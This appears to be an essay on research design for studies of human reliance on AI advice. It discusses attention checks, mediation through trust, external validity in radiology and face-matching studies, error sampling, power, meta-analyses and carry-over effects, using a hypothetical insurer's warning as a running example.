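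In research on AI, an attention check placed after the intervention can cause a similar problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a text. For participants in the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. The researchers intended to exclude anyone who missed it, but 87% missed it.

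The researchers kept these participants after finding that people who decided quickly were no less accurate. Removing them would also have undone any randomisation. People spent about four times as long on the final decision with a text explanation as with no explanation, so the display probably affected who noticed the instruction. The group without explanations could not have taken the test.

A milder problem remained because technical failures and an ordinary attention question at the end removed 12 of the 75 people shown bar charts but only one of the 75 shown text. Montgomery and colleagues recommend putting attention checks before assignment, so that the intervention can't influence who passes.

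Spillner and colleagues found that the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation. This is weak evidence of a causal effect. They collected the text group's data in a later round with a different AI system, so participants were not randomly assigned between the two groups. They also controlled for time spent on the final decision, which the type of explanation strongly affected. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

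Comparing people who opened an explanation with a control group is just as risky. Suppose the insurer puts explanations behind a button, and only the careful reviewers, 40% of the total, click it. Careful reviewers accept 8 of 20 wrong verdicts and the others accept 14, with or without explanations. The control group averages 11.6, so the explanations seem to prevent 3.6 errors per person who opened them.

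People who look at the underlying evidence may be those who already doubt the AI. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), use of the underlying evidence was associated with lower trust in the AI. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

The insurer can avoid the problem by comparing everyone offered the button with everyone not offered it. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is correctly zero here. If the offer had lowered accepted errors by an average of one per reviewer, and could only have affected the 40% who clicked, its average effect on them would be 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 errors each. That calculation would be wrong if seeing the button also made reviewers who didn't click it more careful.

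Researchers can safely compare subgroups defined by something measured before the treatment. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, randomly assigned people making financial decisions to an AI that always gave advice or one that sometimes withheld it. Withholding advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves expert and tended to lower it among others. Such a comparison keeps the randomisation if participants rate their expertise before using the AI. However, Blackwell et al. point out that asking a question first can prime people and change how they respond to the treatment.

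### Citations and physicians' decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a striking recent result on citations, but the researchers did not randomise the key variable. They tested CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with its citations, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that gain may have come from thinking again, and the researchers cannot rule this out because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

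The researchers then divided the disagreements by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when CORA was right (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The abstract describes the first row in causal terms, stating that perceived support "increased adoption of correct advice". But every physician saw citations with every answer, and the columns depend on ratings the physicians made after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already half-suspected that she was wrong may have been more willing both to see support in the passages and to switch. Wrong answers that are more plausible may also come with more convincing passages and persuade more people. Chanda and colleagues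 told physicians to judge support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct, and repeated this above every rating. That probably helped, but the ratings were still not randomly assigned.

The association is strong. When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases with perceived support and two of 25 without, a ratio of about eight. For another factor to explain the whole gap, it would have to be at least eight times as common among the cases with perceived support. A background trait such as seniority is unlikely to differ that much, but a physician's growing belief that CORA is right could, because it might influence both her rating of the citations and her final answer. The number of cases is also small, and the 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%.

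Even if perceived support does cause switching, hiding citations might not help, because perceived support was a useful sign that CORA was right. In the disagreements where one side was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when physicians perceived support and 67% when they didn't. When they perceived support, physicians switched to a right answer 93 times and gave up a right answer 15 times.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of harmful reliance are "imprecise and observational". They propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately. Right and wrong answers would each appear with passages that support them, passages that only concern the same topic, passages that contradict them, or no citations. If researchers assigned the citations at random after each physician's first answer, they could compare RSR across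 types of citation without relying on anyone's rating. For now, the study is good evidence that physicians' judgements of citations predict when they will defer to AI, but weaker evidence that adding a convincing citation makes them defer.

### What it means for an intervention to work through trust

Suppose the insurer's trial shows that the warning lowers both trust in the AI and the number of wrong verdicts reviewers accept. The insurer may conclude that the warning works by lowering trust. This makes trust a mediator, a variable through which an intervention is said to work. The usual analysis fits two equations:

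trust = constant + (a × warning) + noise

accepted errors = constant + (c × warning) + (b × trust) + noise

Here, a is the warning's effect on trust, and b is the difference in accepted errors associated with one more point of trust among people in the same group. The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the total effect that supposedly works through trust. The direct effect, c, is the rest of the total effect.

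*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) is a typical recent example, although its outcome is trust and its mediator is perceived understanding. It tested AI-written explanations of charts that show how an AI model reached its outputs. The explanations raised trust ratings by 0.255 points, and the analysis attributed 0.239 of that, or 94%, to better perceived understanding. It arrived at this figure largely because the people whose understanding ratings rose most also had the largest increases in trust ratings. People who liked the explanations might have raised both ratings for that reason, as in a one-sitting survey.

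### Why randomising the intervention does not randomise trust

The lottery decides who sees the warning, but reviewers' experiences and temperaments still affect how much they trust the AI. Suppose the warning lowers trust by 0.5 standard deviations and accepted errors by 0.3, and that errors fall entirely because the warning reminds people to open the file. Trust has no effect on errors, but the two correlate at 0.5 within each group because reviewers who had easy claims in the past both trust the AI more and check less. Even with perfect randomisation, the analysis would estimate b at 0.5 and the indirect effect at −0.25. The insurer would then report that 83% of the warning's effect works through trust, when the true figure is zero.

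Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, define the indirect effect using potential outcomes. Let M(1) be the trust a reviewer would have with the warning and M(0) the trust she would have without it. For a reviewer who sees the warning, the indirect effect is:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The first term is the number of errors she accepts when she sees the warning. The second is the number she would accept if she saw the warning but kept the trust she would have had without it. No trial can show the second term for any reviewer, though an ordinary trial can show the first for some of them.

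Imai, Keele and Yamamoto prove that researchers can still estimate the average indirect effect under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, the intervention is as good as randomly assigned, which a lottery ensures. Second, among people who received the same intervention and had the same recorded characteristics beforehand, the mediator is also as good as randomly assigned. For the insurer, the second part means that two warned reviewers with similar records differ in trust only for reasons unrelated to how many errors they would accept.

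The data cannot show whether the second part is true. It fails if an unmeasured trait, such as general caution, affects both trust and acceptance, or if the warning changes something else that affects both. For example, a reviewer who opens more files because of the warning may find more of the AI's mistakes, and so trust it less and accept fewer errors. The insurer can't solve this by logging every file she opens and adding the log to the second equation, because opening files is itself a post-treatment variable.

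The same doubt applies to Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation of their result. They argue that withholding some advice reduced the mental burden on self-rated experts, which made them more receptive to the rest. They randomised whether the AI withheld advice, but not the burden. People who disagreed with the advice more often may have found it more tiring and accepted less of it, in which case burden and acceptance would be related even if reducing the burden had no effect on acceptance.

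### Randomising trust as well

One way to test whether trust is the cause is to manipulate it directly. The insurer could randomly show some reviewers a true account of the AI's successes and others a true account of its failures, then compare how many errors each group accepts. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that such experiments improve on ordinary mediation analysis but cannot remove every threat to it.

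It is difficult to change the mediator, trust, without changing anything else. Telling reviewers about the AI's failures may lower their trust, but it may also teach them which kinds of claim the AI gets wrong. If they then accept fewer errors, the cause could be this knowledge rather than lower trust.

Even when experiments manipulate trust perfectly, differences between people can make the conclusion drawn from them wrong. Suppose the warning lowers trust by one point in half the reviewers, who are so rushed that they accept the same verdicts whatever they think of the AI. The other half would accept four fewer errors for each point of trust they lost, but the warning does not affect their trust. One experiment would show that the warning lowers trust by half a point on average, and another that losing a point of trust prevents two errors on average. Multiplying these suggests that the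 warning prevents one error per reviewer by lowering trust, when it prevents none that way for any reviewer. This is why Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, warn that randomising both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to identify a mechanism.

A more modest experiment would test how much of the warning's effect disappears when reviewers' trust can't change much. The insurer could tell half of all reviewers exactly how accurate the AI is, and randomise the warning within each half. If the warning prevented 2 errors among reviewers who weren't told and 0.5 among those who were, the difference of 1.5 might be due to changes in trust, or the warning might be less useful to people who already know how often the AI fails. This design could not separate the two explanations.

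### Sensitivity analysis and total effects

Researchers who have only the standard trial can calculate how badly the untestable assumption would have to fail before their conclusion changed. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto do this with ρ (rho), the correlation between the noise terms in the two equations. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. In these equations, the indirect effect is zero when ρ equals the correlation between mediator and outcome within the groups. In the example of the warning that reminded people to open files, this happens at 0.5, the correlation that past experience created.

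In *Show me the evidence*, trust correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation. If a mediation analysis found the same correlation within its groups, a single hidden factor would have to correlate at about 0.65 with both trust and reliance to fully explain it. Those are strong correlations, but several weaker factors could together have the same effect. Researchers have to judge whether such hidden factors are plausible, because they cannot determine the true value of ρ from the data. The method also doesn't cover hidden factors that the intervention changes, such as the number of files opened.

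The safest course is to report the warning's total effects on trust and on accepted errors as separate results, without claiming that one produced the other. The insurer can decide whether to keep the warning without knowing the mechanism, but it would need to know more about the mechanism to design a better warning. For that, it could use implicit mediation analysis, which Montgomery and colleagues take from Gerber and Green. Researchers add or remove parts of an intervention and compare the total effects. The insurer could randomly assign reviewers to see only the statement that the AI makes mistakes, only the instruction to check the file, both or neither. If the instruction alone prevented as many errors as the full warning, the insurer could drop the statement about mistakes without establishing what either part did to trust.

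## How tasks, AI errors and participants shape laboratory results

Even if the insurer counted accepted errors and kept every participant it randomised, it might still learn little about how the warning would work in its own office. Random assignment shows the warning's effect only on the people who took part, for the claims they judged and the AI they used. External validity is the extent to which the result also holds for other people, cases and conditions.

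Suppose the AI makes obvious mistakes, which contradict the first page of the file, and subtle ones, which come to light only in a later medical report. The warning lowers acceptance of obvious mistakes by 30 percentage points and of subtle ones by 5. Its overall effect is:

overall effect = (share obvious × effect on obvious) + (share subtle × effect on subtle)

If 80% of the mistakes in the experiment are obvious, the warning lowers acceptance by 25 points. If only 20% of the mistakes in the office are obvious, it lowers acceptance by 10 points. An analyst who had recorded the type of each mistake could reweight the results to match the office's mix of mistakes, assuming that the warning's effect on each type is the same in both places. Reweighting can't correct for conditions that everyone in the experiment shared, such as low pay or the knowledge that no customer would suffer.

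### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

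| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists is the difference between receiving right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with no advice. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that the researchers acknowledged they had made no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right suggestions raised it by about the same amount.

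The two columns also cover different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read, part of the gap would have appeared without any suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, credits the study with strong internal validity because it compares each reader's performance under right and wrong advice. This controls for differences between readers but not between mammograms.

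Sánchez gives three reasons not to apply the percentages to clinics: the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The simulation may matter least, because in another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

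Some of the radiologists' later deference was a sensible response to the ten correct suggestions they saw first, which made the AI look more accurate than it was on the later cases. It was right on 70% of those, and an AI with that accuracy would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy, and could tell that all ten suggestions were right, would reasonably have estimated it at about 92%. However, clinicians who use a very accurate AI will also see many correct outputs before an error, so the ten correct suggestions may have been more realistic than the frequent errors that followed.

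The study is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it does not provide a rate of automation bias that a hospital could use to predict missed cancers.

### Errors and rare cases that appear too often

Whether a given warning has a net benefit depends on how the AI's error rate compares with the break-even rate calculated earlier. The error rate can also change how participants behave. Those who keep noticing errors may start to check everything, and would then look more careful in the laboratory than they are at work.

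Researchers make rare events more common in experiments to keep the number of cases manageable. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez summarises, standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. At that rate, an experiment would need about 20,000 mammograms to include 100 detectable cancers, so most reader studies use an "enriched" set with a higher proportion of cancers.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared reading a cancer-enriched set of mammograms with routine screening work. Three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital's screening programme, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years. They read the set first without AI, then with it at least six weeks later. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the readers caught, and specificity is the share of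 healthy women they correctly cleared.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched study, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was among the cases and became readier to flag it. The AI flagged cancer less often than they did, and it seemed to make them miss cancers by moving them towards its own rate. Radiologists who began at the routine sensitivity of 61% and specificity of 98% would have raised their sensitivity and lowered their specificity by moving towards the AI's rate. Enriching the study with cancer cases may therefore have reversed the AI's apparent effect on missed cancers.

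The comparison with routine screening was not randomised. Different radiologists did the original readings, and they could see biopsy history and any symptoms the woman had reported, which the study radiologists could not. These differences may explain some of the gap in sensitivity and specificity.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) directly varied how often two photographs showed different people. Participants judged whether each pair matched, with help from an AI, in blocks where 5%, 10% or 50% of the pairs were mismatches. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the blocks, although participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. This is weak evidence that the share of mismatches doesn't affect accuracy. The 5% block contained only two mismatched pairs, and each block used different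 photographs, so an unusually easy or hard pair could have hidden a difference.

A randomised comparison within an enriched study can still be sound. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that enrichment may have made second readers more vigilant, so the share of errors they corrected cannot be used as an estimate for screening programmes. It argues that comparisons between workflows remain internally valid because every group had the same mix of cases. That is correct, but the size of the difference between workflows would carry over to routine screening only if extra vigilance did not change it.

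### Which cases the AI gets wrong

Researchers who simulate an AI choose where it errs, and they may choose mistakes that are unusually easy or hard to spot. Real errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of cases. Kokje and colleagues used predictions from a real face-recognition model, which was right on 92.9% of face pairs. Of its 14 errors, 11 involved Arab faces and three involved white faces, although the sets were the same size. Most participants were white, and people are generally worse at matching faces of another race, so most of the AI's errors were probably on faces where these participants were less able to notice them.

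A simulation that placed 14 errors at random across the photographs would not have reproduced this overlap, and would probably have made human oversight look more effective. The insurer can avoid this problem by testing its reviewers on verdicts its own AI got wrong.

### Participants, pay and suspicion

Novices may respond to AI errors differently from experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers rated brain scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Testing only inexperienced readers would have overstated the harm to experts, though Dratsch and colleagues found that expertise offered only partial protection.

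Pay also affects whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose participants lose 50 cents for each wrong answer, and an extra minute checking the AI raises their accuracy from 80% to 90%. Checking then earns them five cents a minute on average, or $3 an hour. Someone who accepts the AI's answer and moves on may be making good use of their time. Participants paid a flat fee have even less reason to check, whereas a claims reviewer may worry that a mistake will anger a customer or lead to a bad audit.

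Participants may also guess what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour to fit, which psychologists call a demand effect. If everyone suspects that the researchers have planted AI errors, both groups will reject more of the AI's verdicts, and comparing the groups may cancel out much of that change. But a warning shown to only one group can make that group alone suspicious. Reviewers in an office may soon ignore small print that says "this system makes mistakes", while participants in an experiment may infer from it that the study is about the AI's mistakes. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the hint is part of the warning that the researchers assign.

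The insurer could reduce the problem by showing the control group a neutral notice of the same size and telling everyone that the study is about claims handling. It could also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was for. It should not exclude participants who guessed correctly, because the warning may have helped them guess.

### Long runs of similar trials

Reviewing 50 short cases in one sitting is tedious, and bored participants may stop checking the AI's advice. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) noted that well-known experiments reporting overreliance had used 20 to 50 tasks, and tested whether the number of tasks caused the overreliance.

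The study's 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI prediction shown above the text. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, and one prediction in each block was wrong. Some participants did all the blocks in one session, while others received one block at a time by WhatsApp, at least an hour apart. Within each group, only some participants saw explanations of the predictions.

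Participants sped up over the series and agreed with the AI more often. In the single-session groups, the fitted rate of agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. This fits the theory that long series cause overreliance, but people might also come to trust an AI over time regardless of how researchers space the tasks.

The spaced sessions were meant to separate these explanations but did not. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overreliance between one session and several when they compared participants' averages (p = 0.208). When they compared averages for each block, participants with several sessions were significantly more overreliant, by about 11 points, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

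Comparing participants is more reliable than comparing block averages, because each condition had only about 12 people and the same people contributed to all ten of its averages. If one condition happened to include several trusting people, all ten averages would be high, and the block analysis would count this as ten pieces of evidence. Spacing out the sessions may not have reduced fatigue, since participants complained about how many there were. The experiment doesn't show how much of the overreliance in earlier studies was due to the length of those studies.

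### When following wrong advice is good judgement

Researchers often describe participants who accept wrong advice as biased. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can support this description only if it gave participants enough information to work out the best answer in principle.

In one of their invented examples, participants decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed, which can determine the best choice. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and the participant has no other information about the flight.

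| | 10% of flights delayed | 50% of flights delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed flights predicted to be late, per 1,000 flights | 80 | 400 |
| Punctual flights predicted to be late, per 1,000 flights | 180 | 100 |
| Chance of delay when the AI predicts one | 31% | 80% |
| Best choice when the AI predicts a delay | Book | Do not book |

Following the prediction is right in only one of the two columns, and participants can't tell which one applies. The invented study also displays the AI's confidence, but doesn't make clear whether that figure takes the prediction into account. If people who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, the researchers may conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that following wrong predictions more often does not show poor judgement here, because the study didn't give participants what they needed to judge well.

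A fully informed person will sometimes follow wrong advice for good reasons. If a flight has an 80% chance of delay, it is always best not to book it, although one in five such flights will leave on time. So accepting a wrong output, the narrower meaning of overreliance, is not in itself evidence of bias.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021 against their standard. In 39, the standard applied and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, and 25 did so in none. The other four were described in too little detail to tell. At least 14 of the 39 paid a flat fee, so participants' earnings did not depend on the decisions the researchers scored.

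These counts depend on judgement. Two of the researchers divided the experiments between them and discussed the difficult ones, so they did not check every classification independently. The standard is also easier to meet in some studies than in others. Someone asked to classify photographs as accurately as possible probably understands the goal without a formal scoring rule, but may still not know how often the AI misclassifies blurred ones.

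The argument doesn't undermine randomised comparisons of behaviour. Hullman and colleagues state that a well-designed experiment can still show that access to AI raised accuracy, even if participants received no scoring rule. The insurer could likewise learn that its warning led reviewers to accept fewer errors, but it could not conclude that the unwarned reviewers had been irrational.

Supplying all the relevant information can also make an experiment less realistic. Claims reviewers rarely know how accurate the AI is on each type of file, and the insurer wants to know how they behave without that knowledge. Hullman and colleagues respond that withholding information does not recreate real working conditions, because participants lack a reviewer's goals and experience. This objection is fair when the participants are untrained volunteers, but weaker when they are the insurer's own reviewers.

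### Why four AI errors are a small sample

An experiment with 400 participants can still provide very little information about AI errors. If everyone sees the same 20 claims and the AI is wrong on four, the experiment includes only four errors. A warning may work well on those four because they happen to involve missing signatures, which are easy to find once someone looks.

Let N be the number of reviewers in each group and K the number of wrong verdicts that they all see. The uncertainty in the warning's estimated effect has three sources:

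variance of the estimate = (2 × variance between reviewers ÷ N) + (variance of the effect between claims ÷ K) + (2 × leftover variance ÷ (N × K))

Adding reviewers reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. An analysis that treats the claims as fixed omits the middle term, so its result applies only to those claims. The insurer wants to know about claims it has not yet received.

The table's figures depend on three assumed standard deviations: 15 percentage points for differences in acceptance rates between reviewers, 15 points for differences in the warning's effect between claims, and 43 points for the remaining variation in individual decisions.

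| Reviewers per group | Wrong verdicts seen | 95% margin for these claims | 95% margin for similar new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | ±5.2 points | ±15.6 points |
| 2,000 | 4 | ±1.6 points | ±14.8 points |
| 200 | 40 | ±3.2 points | ±5.7 points |
| 20 | 40 | ±10.2 points | ±11.2 points |

An experiment with 20 reviewers per group judging 40 errors predicts the effect on new claims better than one with 2,000 per group judging four. If the first experiment finds that the warning lowers acceptance by 10 points, an analyst who treats the claims as fixed will report an interval from about a 5-point to a 15-point decrease. The interval for new claims runs from a 26-point decrease to a 6-point increase, and even this is too narrow, because four claims are too few to show how much the effect varies between claims.

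Treating cases as fixed also leads to false positives. If the warning had no average effect across all possible claims, but its effect varied between claims as assumed here, about half of experiments like the first would still produce a statistically significant result in one direction or the other.

Kokje and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating both participants and face pairs as samples. In their first experiment, face pairs varied in difficulty about four times as much as participants varied in ability. Participants made 13,536 decisions with AI predictions, but the AI was wrong on only 14 pairs. As a result, the estimated reduction in the odds of a correct answer when the AI was wrong had a wide 95% interval, from 72% to 93%.

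The aneurysm study compared its 360 readings with the minimum its power analysis required. Nine readers each read 20 cases twice, so the readings carried much less information than 360 independent ones would have.

Realistic error rates make the shortage worse. With an AI that is right 93% of the time, a participant would have to judge about 570 cases to see 40 errors. The insurer can avoid this by giving each reviewer a different batch of claims, drawn at random from a large archive. Everyone would then see a realistic error rate, and the experiment as a whole would cover hundreds of errors.

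### Power, many scores and missing results

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. If the warning truly lowers acceptance by 10 points and the analysis accounts for the sampling of claims, an experiment with 200 reviewers per group and four wrong verdicts has power of about 24%. With 40 wrong verdicts, power rises to 93%.

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. With four wrong verdicts, an estimate would have to be at least about 16 points to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction would exaggerate the true effect by more than half. If journals published only those estimates, the published results would be consistent with one another but all too large.

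Researchers can also choose from many scores, including accuracy, switching, d-prime, trust and time taken. If an intervention has no effect on ten independent scores, the chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Scores from the same decisions are related, so the chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

In a preregistration, researchers commit to a main score and an analysis before they see the data. They can still change the plan, but readers can see that they did. Kokje and colleagues preregistered one type of analysis for their first experiment, then used a different type to match their later experiments. They disclosed the change and published the original analysis in a supplement. A preregistered study can still use unrealistic errors or too few cases, so preregistration isn't evidence of external validity.

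### What 106 experiments show together

A meta-analysis combines many studies, which can offset the low power of each. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis includes 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

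| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI, compared with humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Humans with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The choice of task strongly affected this result. Vaccaro and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with AI, still below the AI alone. When classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with AI, better than either alone. Researchers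 who tested only one of these tasks could have reached opposite conclusions about whether people and AI work well together, depending on which task they chose.

The averages therefore describe the tasks that researchers chose to study. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions between fixed options, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks may not represent practical uses of AI. By the usual measure, 97.7% of the variation between results could not be explained by chance differences in sampling participants. The meta-analysis weighted experiments by their precision across participants and did not account for the number of cases, which ranged from 15 to 500. A result can therefore count as precise even if it depends on a few unusual images.

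Publication bias probably affects the comparison with humans alone more than the comparison with the better of humans or AI alone. Small studies reported larger gains over humans alone than big studies did, which suggests that small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished. The true gain may therefore be smaller than 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better of humans or AI alone. Journals would presumably favour successful teams, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the negative average in that comparison.

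Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, nor did the type of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these factors less attention. But these results come from comparing experiments that also differed in task, AI and pay, so they are much weaker evidence than trials that randomise explanations.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the average looks poor because participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, 30 tasks and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer as they went along. According to Berger and colleagues' supplement, all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory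 or online settings.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

Performance here is again relative to that of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. The differences do not exactly match the gaps between the columns because Berger and colleagues summarised each quantity separately. The differences suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

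Feedback could plausibly help, but none of the 74 papers randomised it, so the evidence comes from comparing different studies. Researchers may have given feedback mostly in tasks that suited people. In the meta-analysis, experiments where humans alone beat the AI scored one standard deviation higher than those where the AI was better. If such experiments were 34 percentage points more common among the studies with feedback, this alone could produce the 0.34 difference between studies with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. This makes any one of those factors less likely to explain the whole difference, but it doesn't rule out combinations of them or unrecorded factors. Berger and colleagues call the results correlational and ask for experiments that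 vary feedback directly.

Feedback may also mislead. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants received feedback during a round where the AI was always right. They then relied on it more and made more mistakes when it began to err. The insurer may also learn that a denial was wrong only if the customer appeals, and nobody appeals against a payment that should have been refused. A trial in its office should randomise feedback that the insurer could actually provide, such as a monthly audit of randomly chosen claims.

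## Repeated use and effects that carry over between cases

The insurer could test the warning in its own office by having the software randomize, for each claim, whether to display it. This would be cheap, and each reviewer would handle claims with and without the warning. But the comparison assumes no interference, meaning that a warning on one claim does not change how the reviewer handles the next.

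The assumption is reasonable when a doctor gives a pill to one patient and a placebo to another, but doubtful when the same person makes every decision and can remember the earlier ones. Suppose reviewers who never see a warning accept 70% of wrong verdicts. In a trial that shows the warning on half of the claims, reviewers accept 50% of wrong verdicts where it appears, and 60% where it doesn't because they still remember it. The measured reduction is 10 points, although acceptance on the warned claims has fallen 20 points from 70%.

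Interference can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. If reviewers take a missing warning to mean that a claim is safe, they might accept 80% of wrong verdicts on unwarned claims and 50% on warned ones. The trial would then show a 30-point reduction, although acceptance across all claims had fallen only from 70% to 65%.

### How past cases can change a judge's decisions

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analyse trials in which a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In their model, the judge has a default decision for each case. When the recommendation differs from it, she follows the recommendation with a probability that Raji and Liu call her responsiveness. They propose three ways in which earlier cases could change it:

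- **Treatment exposure:** responsiveness = baseline + a × share of past cases in which she saw a recommendation
- **Capacity constraint:** responsiveness = baseline − a × share of past cases in which she saw a high-risk alert
- **Low trust:** responsiveness = baseline − a × share of past cases in which she saw the algorithm make an error

The exposure model assumes that people want to be consistent, so a judge who gets a recommendation only now and then may stick to her usual routine and ignore it. The capacity model applies to people who can act on only a limited number of alerts. The low-trust model requires the judge to find out about errors, which she often can't do. For example, if she detains a defendant, she will never learn whether he would have committed a crime if released.

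Raji and Liu also describe a version of the exposure model with a cut-off. Suppose a judge follows a recommendation only if she has seen one in more than 60% of her past cases, and the recommendation conflicts with her own decision in 20 of every 100 cases. If a trial shows her recommendations in a random half of cases, she passes the cut-off only by chance. The probability is about 17% after ten cases and under 2% after 100, so the trial finds almost no effect. If the court then shows her a recommendation in every case, she passes the cut-off at once and changes 20 decisions in every 100.

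The gradual versions produce smaller errors, which are not always in the same direction. In the table, the baseline is 0.5 and a is 0.4. The algorithm recommends detention for 20 defendants in every 100 whom the judge would have released, and it never recommends release for a defendant the judge would have detained. Half of its outputs are high-risk alerts, and 20% are visibly wrong.

| Model | Rise in detentions found when half of cases get a recommendation | Rise when every case gets one |
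|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | 14 points | 18 points |
| Capacity constraint | 8 points | 6 points |
| Low trust | 9.2 points | 8.4 points |

Randomising cases therefore underestimates the effect of full deployment in the exposure model and overestimates it in the other two. An analyst who doesn't know which model applies can't tell which way to correct the result.

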